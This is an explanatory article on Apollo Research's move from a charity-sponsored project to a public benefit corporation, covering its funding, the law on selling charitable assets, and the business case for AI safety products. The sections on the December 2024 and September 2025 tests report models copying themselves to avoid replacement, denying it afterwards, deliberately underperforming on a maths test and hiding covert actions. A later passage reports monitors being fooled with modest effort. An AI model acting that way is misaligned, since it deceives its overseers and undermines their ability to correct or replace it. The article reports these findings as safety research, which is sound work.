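# Apollo Research's change from a sponsored non-profit to a public benefit corporation

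## Apollo Research and what it announced in January 2026

Apollo Research is a London AI safety organisation that tests the most capable AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It began in May 2023 as a project inside a larger charity. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving that arrangement to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interests. The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit side at a price that an outside firm had assessed. It also raised a seed round (a young company's first substantial sale of shares to investors), led by 50Y. A separate team would build products for sale, starting with agent monitoring software, which reviews what an AI agent does and flags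 harmful or unwanted actions. Apollo's researchers would continue to test models for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two seats on the future board would go to "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations.

### Scheming and how to test for it

Scheming requires a goal the developers did not want and some concealment of that goal, so a model that botches a task or invents a citation is faulty but not necessarily scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who earns more by breaking the law and covers it up. From the outside, a trader who does this well looks as lawful as an honest colleague and better at the job.

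The concealment makes the usual method of fixing a model unreliable. Engineers normally train a model until the unwanted output disappears. With scheming, the output may disappear because the model no longer schemes or because it hides the behaviour better, and the test results look the same in both cases. OpenAI also expects scheming to become a bigger problem as models grow more capable, whereas many other machine learning faults fade.

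An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research's best-known early evaluations tested whether a model was able to deceive its users, not how often it did so in ordinary use. Apollo originally planned to work up to deception by testing its parts separately. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, it proposed testing whether a model has goals, can reason about means to an end, and can recognise its own situation. Apollo compared this to finding out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but could not build one.

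In the same post, the team predicted that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool all behavioural tests, so evaluators would need some "white box" access, to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Half of the first research agenda was therefore interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Only the developers of the most advanced models can grant that access, so Apollo would depend on their cooperation whatever its legal form.

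### A project inside a charity

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that hosts a project without its own charitable status, receives donations on the project's behalf and is responsible for how the project spends them. The January 2026 announcement does not name Apollo's sponsor, but Apollo Research (2023) said on its launch page of 29 May 2023 that it was a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities and therefore had 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation, founded in 2018, that works on global health, animal welfare and AI, and also runs a sponsorship programme.

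When Rethink Priorities invited applications for 2024, it said that a project's founders keep their autonomy and make the decisions, while the sponsor provides operational support and fiduciary oversight and shares its tax-exempt status. The services in its *Special Projects* include receiving tax-exempt grants, employing staff through the sponsor's American or British legal entities, running payroll, handling contracts and helping with visas. Fees for new projects typically start at 14%. An undated donation page from Apollo Research asked people to give to Rethink Priorities and then send an email earmarking the money, all of which the sponsor would assign to Apollo.

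Sponsorship suits a group that wants to start work quickly, but is less suitable for a growing organisation. Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, said the sponsor had let the team launch far more quickly than it could have alone. Apollo planned to leave the sponsor after six to twelve months.

Apollo Research took much longer to leave its sponsor than its leaders had planned. In the last quarter of 2024, a separate organisation, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, gained non-profit status in the United States. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) gives the leaders' plan to leave the sponsor in the following quarter, in the hope of gaining more autonomy, lower costs and governance of their own design. In late 2025, however, Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, counted Apollo among nine projects that his organisation had supported that year. Davis calls all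 nine "fiscal sponsees" in one place but elsewhere counts eight sponsored projects and one service contract, so Apollo's exact status by then is uncertain. Rethink Priorities now lists Apollo as a "previously sponsored project". There is no sign of a second sponsor, so Rethink Priorities is almost certainly the one that Apollo was leaving in January 2026.

### From the launch to the first contracts

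The forum post lists eight starting members. Marius Hobbhahn was director and chief executive, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes him as a co-founder. Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Akin ran operations, and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were research scientists, though Scheurer was due to start some months later. The eighth member, Beren Millidge, soon left for another opportunity.

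Apollo had enough money to start but not much more. It estimated its first-year shortfall at $1.4 million and at first thought it could make good use of an additional $4–6 million. Within a week it had changed its hiring plans and raised that figure to $7–10 million. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes the grant as funding research into ways to evaluate a model's safety and alignment, mainly through interpretability and detecting deception, with some planned work on AI governance. A later grant of $2,178,700, described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*, brought the funder's total to about $3.7 million.

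Apollo began working with the British government early. On 30 October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the government, announced a partnership with Apollo on the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. Days later, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Apollo demonstrated that a large language model under pressure could strategically deceive the people it was working for. The UK AI Safety Institute, which took over the Taskforce's work, then hired Apollo to help build evaluations for deception.

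In a report on its first year, Apollo Research (2024) described two more pieces of work for AI companies. It had red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release, attacking it to find weaknesses, and had advised an unnamed developer on the part of a safety policy that dealt with deceptive models. Its staff had grown from 7 to 15 full-time posts in about eight months. Apollo had also appointed three official advisers in April 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, became its first mission director in 2026. Apollo's funding up to May 2024 had come from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. It did not name the two customers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had paid for the red-teaming.

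By December 2024, a year before Apollo had any shareholders, commercial income was a regular part of the non-profit's budget, though it did not publish what share. The income came from governments and frontier AI companies, including some whose models Apollo examined. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. It had also widened its partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft.

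### The tests of December 2024

Apollo's reputation rests largely on *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, which it published on 5 December 2024. The researchers tested six frontier models. Several were capable of scheming "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal", according to *Scheming research*, Apollo's index of its papers. "In-context" means that the conflict behind the scheming arose from the instructions and documents in the test, not from a bad goal trained into the models beforehand.

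TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception* describes one scenario in detail. The researchers told Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, that it was an agent at a fictional company with the goal of advancing renewable energy worldwide, and that nothing else mattered. Company files then revealed that the management wanted to protect its profits from existing energy infrastructure, and that it was about to shut the model down and install another. In some runs the model responded by copying what appeared to be its own files to the new server, overwriting the replacement. Asked about this afterwards, it answered that it was not sure what had happened and had no ability to copy itself. (The files were dummies. Apollo had no access to the real model's files and could not have supplied them.)

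Apollo ran such tests hundreds of times per model. In the copying scenario, models behaved deceptively in 0.3% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. Without the "nothing else matters" instruction, some models still did so in about 1% of cases. When questioned afterwards, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B confessed in over 80% of cases, while o1 confessed in only about 20%. According to TIME, o1 was also the only model to scheme at least once in every scenario it faced.

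Another experiment tested for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Apollo gave the models the goal of driving progress through mathematical research and asked them to do as well as they could on a simple maths test. According to the files, the developers would remove a model's mathematical skills if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had reason to do badly. It could underperform even when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, or "chain of thought", where such behaviour is easiest to spot. Sonnet and Opus also underperformed when they had no mathematical goal, which Apollo attributed to a goal of staying helpful that they had acquired in training.

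Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, called the results "the closest I've seen to a smoking gun". Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety non-profit Redwood Research, was more cautious. He said that results like these often change with small changes of wording, though in his experience they are more often off by 50% than by 90%. Hobbhahn said that Apollo did not claim the scenarios were realistic or that models of that time could cause a catastrophe. The tests were meant to show whether the models could scheme at all, so a few clear cases are enough, even if the rates are low. They do not show how often a model would scheme in actual use.

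A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Apollo's researchers had proposed that a developer could make one by arguing that its model is unable to scheme, that the model could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would work even if it tried to scheme. After December 2024, Apollo held that the argument from inability no longer worked in general. It recommended that developers monitor the chain of thought of their most capable models, and it planned to shift its own work to designing and testing controls from about the second quarter of 2025. The agent monitoring product of 2026 grew out of this work, or is at least closely related to it.

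### The training study of September 2025

Apollo and OpenAI studied whether developers can train models not to scheme, and published their results on 17 September 2025. They used "covert actions", the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task, as a measurable proxy for scheming. They found these actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

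The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini using deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model a written set of principles and has it reason about them before it acts. The principles forbade covert action and strategic deception. They also required the model to report violations, and to refuse and escalate when it could not comply. To check whether the training generalized to unfamiliar situations, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which different researchers had built separately and by different methods.

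| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but two findings make it less reassuring. On a separate OpenAI test, made of conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, the same kind of training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the figures directly, because they were measured differently, and says it does not fully understand why the drop was smaller. The researchers also found that covert actions became more frequent when they removed remarks about being tested from the models' chain of thought, and less frequent when they added such remarks. The anti-scheming training had itself made these remarks more common, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising an evaluation. The researchers could not determine how much.

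OpenAI led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis. Apollo also built training environments, so it helped develop the remedy it was testing. For the length of the project, OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, which ordinary customers cannot see. The study would not have been possible without that access. OpenAI renewed the partnership afterwards, and Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025.

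### Money, and an option left open in 2023

Despite this success, Apollo's funding remained insecure. In May 2024 its leaders reported that fundraising had taken far more of their time than they expected, at the expense of the actual work. Some people they wanted to hire or keep had gone to industry because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries. Apollo's December 2024 update described most of the first year's difficulties as resolved, but not funding. Apollo was "still looking for recurring 7-figure long-term commitments from philanthropic funders", and the search had "meaningfully detracted" from the time its leaders gave to technical work and management. They wanted to hire more people and pay what they called less uncompetitive salaries.

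Both reports are also appeals for donations, which is a reason to read the complaint about funding with a little caution. Apollo was not close to running out of money. It had kept an average of nine months' spending in reserve, above its own minimum of six, and its expenses for the first three quarters of 2024 were within 3% of budget. It had hired five full-time staff in half a year, each its first choice for the post. Apollo was short of money that would arrive every year without a new fundraising campaign, and this limited how fast it could grow more than whether it could carry on.

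In January 2026 Apollo said that it had publicly contemplated the change since its launch. Its 2023 forum post confirms this, although the shorter announcement on its own website does not mention it. In the post's "Status" section, the founders wrote that they had not settled on a legal structure and were considering both a pure non-profit and "limited for-profit entities such as public benefit corporations". The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and on whether they could find a product that both made money and increased safety. They suggested paid auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools, but did not mention agent monitoring.

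In the same post, the founders said they were wary of the "potentially misaligned incentives" of the commercial route, and that in an optimal world philanthropic or public money would cover all their costs. If they did take that route, they would make sure they had no legal obligation to maximise profit, and they would choose investors who shared their safety goals. They were unsure whether a for-profit company could be fully compatible with the mission of reducing catastrophic risks. When a reader asked in the comments why Apollo had decided to be a not-for-profit, given how lucrative audits might become, the reply was that it had not yet decided.

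## Why Apollo chose to become a company

By January 2026 Apollo's leaders thought they had found the kind of product that the founders had hoped for in 2023. Apollo Research gave three reasons for becoming a PBC, which look like this when written out as arguments:

1. Demand for Apollo's safety research and evaluations is growing quickly, and will go on growing as AI becomes more capable and riskier. A non-profit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. Therefore a PBC will serve the mission better.
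2. Safety research and tools are drastically behind what the risks call for. Catching up takes a much larger effort, and a PBC can reach that size more easily. Therefore Apollo should be a PBC.
3. AI will spread through the entire economy, so frontier AI safety will become a large market. Apollo wants to build and shape that market. Therefore (Apollo left this conclusion implicit) it should be a company with something to sell.

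The first two arguments assume that companies grow more easily than charities, which Apollo did not defend in the announcement. Its own history is weak evidence for this, since the non-profit had already sold evaluations to governments and AI companies. The assumption is probably based on the fact that a non-profit has no shares to sell, so it cannot raise money from investors against future income. The third argument does not show that the market would turn out worse without Apollo. Unless that is true, a large market is a reason for somebody to sell safety tools, but not for Apollo in particular to do so.

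Hobbhahn gave most of the missing reasoning in an essay he published alongside the announcement. It was a personal post that others at Apollo do not necessarily agree with, and he said he was not fully confident in the idea himself.

### What counts as an AGI safety product

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn (2026) defines these as products that "both meaningfully increase AGI safety and are profitable". He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He thinks the case is less clear for the superintelligent systems that might follow.

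He sets five requirements for the product. It should speed up safety work in particular, have a clear hypothesis for why it would still help with AGI-level systems, and make the deployment of AI agents safer. Improving it for the customer should also improve safety at the frontier, and it has to make a profit. The requirement about customers is the most demanding, because a product such as a filter that stops a shop's chatbot from swearing may sell very well without teaching its makers anything about scheming.

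He thinks five fields fit: tools for running evaluations, monitoring and control of agents, interpretability, automated red-teaming, and computer security. His examples include the companies Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and the AI Underwriting Company, and Apollo's own monitoring product. He also includes two tools from non-profits, Inspect and Docent, and says for-profits could have built them too. That is no doubt true, but Inspect and Docent also show that such tools do not have to come from a company.

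Hobbhahn compares the timing to that of solar power. Scientific problems held solar power back at first, so it belonged in universities. Later the obstacles were manufacturing and adoption, which companies were better placed to deal with. He believes that parts of AI safety have reached a similar point, where feedback from customers is at least as useful as ordinary research. But he says that if market incentives are not close enough to the incentive to reduce extreme risks, AI safety products are "an actively bad idea", because they draw an organisation into less useful work.

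### Whether work on today's AI carries over

The incentives are close enough only if work on current systems helps with later ones. Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to be the same basic kind of neural network as today's, pretrained on large amounts of data and then trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour) on longer and longer tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but none that fundamentally changes this approach.

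If so, a good deal carries over. Tools for running evaluations hardly depend on how a model works inside, and computer security often does not depend on it at all. Some interpretability methods would transfer in part. Monitoring is harder to judge, because future models may no longer reason in readable language. He answers that agents will still have to act through interfaces such as code, which should stay readable for longer. He calls the whole assumption "very load-bearing", and says that anyone who thinks safety first needs a theoretical advance should not be convinced by the rest of his argument.

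Later evidence suggests that this assumption held for the models of early 2026, and that there was room for better monitors. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these models still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught this almost immediately.

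The other half of the argument is that work on customers' problems can also help with extreme risks. Businesses worry that a model will leak private information or that someone will talk it out of its safeguards. People who worry about extreme risks want to know whether an AI system deployed inside its developer is scheming. Hobbhahn accepts that these problems are mostly separate but sees two kinds of overlap. In some cases the obstacle is a missing method, and a well-calibrated monitoring pipeline, once built, is easy to adapt to new kinds of failure. In other cases the same measure helps with both problems. For example, access controls that stop a malicious employee would also hinder a misaligned model. A company can then improve its methods on common failures, where it has many customers and plenty of data, and apply what it learns to the rare and dangerous ones.

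He also argues that the overlap has grown since late 2024, when researchers began to observe "baby versions" of previously theoretical failures, such as in-context scheming. Ordinary users now sometimes run into these too. His example is the coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a user's database.

METR found something similar on a larger scale. Agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Customers therefore have plenty of dishonest shortcuts to report, and a monitor can quickly get better at catching them. It is uncertain whether the monitor would then catch a model that patiently pursues a goal of its own. Customer feedback will not settle this, because customers cannot report deception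 they have not noticed.

### How large the market might be

IT security makes up about 5–10% of the IT market, and Hobbhahn finds it plausible that safety will take a similar share of the AI market. He says the share could be much lower if making AI safe turns out to be technically easy, or much higher if safety becomes the only thing holding back very capable systems.

*About me and Manifund*, an essay from the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts spending on climate change at around $10 billion a year, about 100 times what the world spends on AI safety. That makes safety spending about $100 million a year. The essay also puts frontier AI spending at about 1,000 times safety spending, or $100 billion. A 5–10% share of that would be roughly $5–10 billion a year, 50 to 100 times current safety spending.

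The $100 billion is probably too low by now. Meta alone forecast capital spending of up to $145 billion for 2026, according to The Information's *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*. But nearly all of the predicted growth comes from assuming that safety's share of AI spending will rise from 0.1% to between 5% and 10%. If AI spending tripled and the share stayed at 0.1%, the safety market would be worth $300 million, enough for a few medium-sized companies.

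The comparison with IT security only weakly supports that rise. Companies buy IT security because they bear much of the loss when someone breaks in. If a model escaped human control, most of the harm would fall on people who were never in a position to buy a monitor, so customers have less reason to pay for protection against it. They may well spend 5% of their AI budgets on keeping agents from leaking data and deleting files. That would make a large market, but it would help with extreme risks only to the extent that the same products also protect against them.

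In a shorter version of *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn makes the bolder claim that, for someone who expects AI to take over most economic activity, the potential market is "some meaningful percentage of the entire economy". Banks run on computers, but their security spending is a fraction of their IT budgets, not of their revenue. The claim therefore holds only if spending on AI itself grows to roughly the size of the economy.

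### Why not leave it to ordinary companies

Hobbhahn sees some merit in the objection that, if safety tools are going to be so profitable, people who care about the mission could leave them to others and work on what the market neglects. But he replies that somebody has to create the market first, and he thinks it would take years to appear by default. He also argues that the people who understand AGI safety best work at non-profits and frontier AI companies, and that a purely commercial firm would struggle to replace their experience. In his view, such a firm would tend to respond to failures after they happen, whereas a catastrophe has to be prevented before there is any feedback to learn from. Finally, he suggests that mission-driven companies might set standards that other companies follow.

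The market for securing agents arrived sooner than that. In June 2026 Straiker raised $64 million to find, test and protect the AI agents that businesses use (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). In September HiddenLayer raised $100 million, some of which would go towards securing AI coding agents, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026). Apollo's product monitors the same kind of agent. So investors did not need Apollo to convince them that securing agents was a business. The point about foresight is harder to dismiss, because protecting an agent and watching it for scheming are different jobs, and a security firm can profit from the first without attempting the second.

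### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn concedes that theoretical research and most AI governance work should stay out of companies, because they have no clear business case and a company would be under pressure to drop them. He also thinks some safety research could support a small consultancy but would never interest investors. Apollo itself expects philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research.

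He most often returns to the danger of "getting pulled sideways", when an organisation starts with good intentions and drifts towards whatever makes money. A company might sell safety evaluations to AI developers, then find that they also want capability evaluations and training environments, which are more profitable. It might build safety monitors, then find more money in using them to analyse what models can do. Or it might find that AI developers are too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses, with products that have no clear connection to future risks.

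The last example is uncomfortably close to Apollo's announced plan, which was to start with companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents and then adapt the tools for a broader market. By Hobbhahn's own standard, this is fine as long as there is a clear argument that the work transfers. He admits that such arguments are easy to find, and says he is personally concerned about motivated reasoning. Almost any choice of profit over safety can be defended as a way to fund more safety work later. Sometimes that defense is correct, but his essay offers no test for telling when. He considers monitoring the most obvious candidate for an AGI safety product, but says that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

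In the comments, one reader argued for the drift that Hobbhahn fears. Many successful start-ups change direction at least once, the reader said, so founders who try to derive a perfect first product from the goal of AGI safety will probably fail. The reader thought they would do better to build whatever sells and return to AGI safety a year later with more money and a larger team. This is plausible business advice, but it assumes that the founders will still want to return and that their investors will let them.

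A reader who was also thinking of building monitors raised a more worrying objection. A so-called safety monitor might in practice make AI reliable enough for commercial use, when businesses might otherwise deploy less of it. As a test, the reader suggested asking whether the product could also have come from the capabilities team of a company that cares about safety only to the extent that it is profitable.

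Apollo's side replied that good monitors would probably make AI applications more effective but were very unlikely to push the frontier forward. They said that hundreds of people already work on that full-time, that the harm from letting ordinary developers write code faster seemed very small, and that Apollo had considered the question in depth before choosing monitors. The objector then pointed out that those hundreds of people are not all building monitors, and that more useful AI makes it more profitable to develop the next model. Apollo's reply about research speed does not address this effect on investment. Another commenter saw the same effect as a benefit, because companies have a reason to invest in safety if it makes AI more valuable to deploy, which the commenter called a "negative alignment tax". The two commenters agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether wider use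 of more reliable AI is good.

One commenter also asked why Apollo had become a PBC rather than an ordinary company, since the managers of an ordinary company can defend almost any decision as good for the business in the long run. The commenter thought PBC status might put off some investors, if only slightly. The only evidence in the thread came from a founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, who had not seen any investor care about it at the seed stage and believed the same was true of a second company.

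### The money for computing

Apollo's second reason was scale, which Hobbhahn's essay discusses mostly in terms of computing. He imagines largely automated systems that design and improve evaluations, train monitors or attack models to find weaknesses, so that spending more on computing steadily produces more safety research. In January 2026 this was not yet possible, because the systems still needed too much human intervention. Extrapolating from the previous year's progress, Hobbhahn expected it to become possible to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He would not be surprised if computing became Apollo's largest expense within a few years.

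Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo came to about $3.7 million. The low end of his range is nearly three times that, and the high end is 27 times. He thought philanthropists should pay for some of this work, but that it might be easier to raise money from investors, who he guessed decide much faster on average. Apollo's long search for recurring donations is broadly consistent with that guess.

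On 3 April 2026, ten weeks after the essay, Hobbhahn posted *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (2026), which asks the philanthropists to fund automated safety research on the same scale, in stages. An organisation might first receive $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing, to show that its results improve as it spends more. If they do, the funder adds $14 million, including $10 million for computing. If the trend continues, the next grant, which could follow within a few months, is $108 million, including $100 million for computing. Hobbhahn wants funders to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, and thinks they have been far too conservative for the past five years.

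Companies could also apply, if they used the grant only for the agreed project and published the results in enough detail for the public to benefit. He names monitoring and control as the most obvious area for such grants, and Apollo works in that area, so he has an interest in the proposal. But he is less sure about legal forms than he was in January, when he wrote that for-profits are typically more compatible with the scale that automated research requires. In April he wrote that for-profits might be better at scale and non-profits might be more likely to stay true to their mission, and that he was "not entirely sure" which arguments were stronger. If funders did what he asks, a non-profit could do the same work at the same size, so the case for a company depends at least as much on funders' habits as on what a non-profit can do.

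The main objection in the comments was about measurement. Each stage depends on a number that stands in for safety, such as how many distinct signs of serious misalignment a method finds inside a model. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Hobbhahn proposes looking for more robust measures and stopping a project if people keep finding ways to game them. One commenter noted that $100 million is a considerable fraction of all the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, so a high score would have to mean that the project had removed a considerable fraction of that risk. By Manifund's figures, the whole field spends about that much in a year. Another commenter feared that large grants would leave each organisation improving its own number in isolation, and preferred open collaboration between small teams, academics and companies.

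### How similar organisations pay for their work

Other safety organisations provide a rough test of whether an organisation must become a company to reach scale. Two of the best known, METR and Transluce, are non-profits. METR relies on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a weak source because it is an automatically generated profile, puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million. Transluce, which makes Docent, was aiming to raise $11 million for the year and got about 20% of its funding from customers.

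The other two, Goodfire and Irregular, are on Hobbhahn's list of examples. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes itself as a public benefit corporation. It raised $150 million in February 2026, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Irregular (2025), which tests the security of frontier models, announced $80 million from investors and said it already had millions in annual revenue. A year later it was raising more, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

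| Organisation | Legal form | Main source of money | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Donations | $13.6 million revenue in 2025 |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Donations, with about 20% earned | $11 million target for one year |
| Goodfire | PBC | Investors | $150 million in one round, at a $1.25 billion valuation |
| Irregular | For-profit company | Investors and customers | $80 million announced in 2025 |

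A single round of investment brought in roughly six to fourteen times what these non-profits raise or hope to raise in a year. A company has to make such a round last, so the gap in yearly spending is smaller but still large. Philanthropy has been catching up. In *Our funding*, the non-profit research group Epoch AI lists an October 2026 grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI, another non-profit, announced a larger sum from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Both amounts are well below the $100 million that Hobbhahn has in mind for computing.

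The non-profits are still influential. METR used donations to fund its work on the internal models of four frontier AI companies. More than 25 organisations have used Transluce's Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo. Transluce builds its tools with philanthropic money so that it can design them openly and in the public interest. It wants donations to keep funding public service work when commercial incentives favour other projects, but it also hopes to turn its earned income into "a sustainable business". A non-profit can evidently build widely used software for analysing agents, which is close to what Apollo set up a company to do.

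Investors' money also pays for things other than safety. Goodfire sells a platform for designing and debugging models, and uses interpretability to make scientific discoveries, including a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. This work may be valuable, and Goodfire believes that the same understanding of models will make them safer. But because the money also funds this work, the $150 million does not measure how much investors will pay to reduce extreme risks.

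Non-profits seem to be at the clearest disadvantage on pay. METR's head, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay has risen so steeply. Apollo had the same problem before it became a company. Non-profits can overcome it, since by June 2026 METR was crediting its donors with helping it hire researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

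Organisations sometimes choose their legal form to suit the funding available. Luthien, a small AI safety non-profit, also decided in 2026 to become a PBC, and cited Apollo's arrangements as a reference. It found grant cycles slower than the market it wanted to influence, and was still waiting for the American tax authority to rule on whether donations to it were tax-deductible. It had also won a place at Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. Hobbhahn would prefer researchers to find out whether their work could become a product before they choose a legal form. He suggests that funders pay them for six months to do so, then turn the money into shares if it could and a donation if it could not. He lists Seldon Lab among the few programmes that come close to this, although Luthien had to become a company to join.

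## How the work passed from a charity to a company

Apollo's leaders were free to set up a company, but a charity owned most of the work they had done until then. The new company had to buy whatever it wanted to keep using.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), the sponsor treats a project as one of its own programmes if it legally owns the project's funds and has the final say over their use, an arrangement called "variance power". At the end of 2024, the sponsor's net assets included $1,938,314 of Apollo's money, the largest balance of the eight sponsored projects listed. Legally, Apollo was closer to a department with an earmarked budget than to an independent organisation.

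The same applies to most of what the staff wrote, because in both American and English law the employer normally owns the copyright in work that employees produce as part of their job. Anyone on the sponsor's payroll was employed by either Rethink Priorities or the British subsidiary it set up in 2023 to hire people in the UK.

### The rules on selling charitable assets

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts an organisation from income tax if it works for charitable purposes and none of its net earnings benefit a private shareholder or individual. Its assets must stay in charitable use permanently, even if it closes. This is partly because taxpayers help to pay for them. Apollo Research told American donors that their gifts were tax-deductible, and British donors that they could claim Gift Aid.

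A charity may still sell things, even to a company run by its former staff, but it has to charge fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if neither had to make a deal and both knew the relevant facts. A sale at that price leaves the charity no poorer, and the money it receives for the software has to stay in charitable use, as the software did.

Section 4958 of the code sets the penalties for an insider who pays too little. Suppose a charity sells software worth $3 million to its director for $2 million. The director owes a tax of 25% of the $1 million difference and must repay the difference with interest. A director who doesn't repay it in time owes another 200%, or $2 million. Managers who knowingly approved the sale owe 10% of the difference, up to $20,000.

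An insider is anyone who could substantially influence the charity at any time in the previous five years, so Apollo's founders could not have avoided the rule by resigning first. The term also covers companies in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes. It is less clear whether the founders were insiders of Rethink Priorities. US regulations treat running a substantial part of a charity's activities as evidence of influence, and Apollo's balance was about 13% of Rethink Priorities' net assets.

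The tax authority presumes that a charity sold property at a fair price, and has to show otherwise, if people without a conflict of interest approved the price in advance, relied on suitable data about the value of such property, and recorded their reasons at the time. An outside valuation can supply the data, but somebody independent still has to approve the sale on the charity's behalf.

### Which non-profit, and whose law

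Apollo Research wrote in its announcement that it had compensated "the non-profit entity", which it did not name, and that it had not yet decided whether and how this entity would continue. That uncertainty hardly fits Rethink Priorities, which had just set a core budget of $7.5 million for the coming year in its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025). The seller was therefore more likely the Apollo Research AI Foundation, a separate organization that gained non-profit status in late 2024.

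If so, Rethink Priorities may have transferred Apollo's work to the Foundation beforehand. A charity can give assets to another charity without payment, because the assets stay in charitable use. Rethink Priorities gave other non-profits $3.5 million in grants in 2024 and none in 2023, but it does not name the recipients.

US federal tax law applies to either seller, and state law applies on top of it. Rethink Priorities is a California "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which is a charity without shareholders, not a PBC. Such charities must give California's attorney general, who supervises them, 20 days' notice before selling all or nearly all of their assets outside their ordinary activities. Apollo was only one of Rethink Priorities' projects, so selling it would probably not have required notice. The Foundation may have owned little besides Apollo's work, but its duties would depend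 on the state where it has its legal home.

Apollo Research AI Ltd, a company registered in England and Wales, sells the monitoring product under contracts governed by English law. It claims all intellectual property rights in the product in Apollo Research's *Terms of Service*. Apollo does not explain there who owns this company or how it came to hold those rights. An American charity would still have had a duty to get a fair price if the buyer had used a British company.

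### What a research group has to sell

The property of a group like Apollo can include the code for its evaluations, the simulated companies and files in which it tests models, records of what the models did, unpublished methods, and its name and logo. By its first anniversary, Apollo had published three interpretability papers and was working on tests for the precursors of deception and on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them (Apollo Research, 2024).

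The papers would have added little to the price, because anyone can already use the ideas in them. Private test suites are worth more, partly because a good score means little if a developer has trained its model on the test questions, and privacy helps prevent that. The non-profit may not have had the right to sell some of the material, since a customer that pays for a test may keep the rights to it, and research partners often share the rights to joint work.

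Research on monitors is the most delicate case because Apollo's grant-funded project was very close to the company's first product. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 grantees that received more than $5 million between them. The Forum is an industry body founded by large AI developers. Apollo's project was to build "black box" scheming monitors, which judge an AI agent by what it writes and does without looking inside the model. The price should have included any unpublished code or data from the project that the company reused. The company owed nothing for published findings, which competitors could also use without paying.

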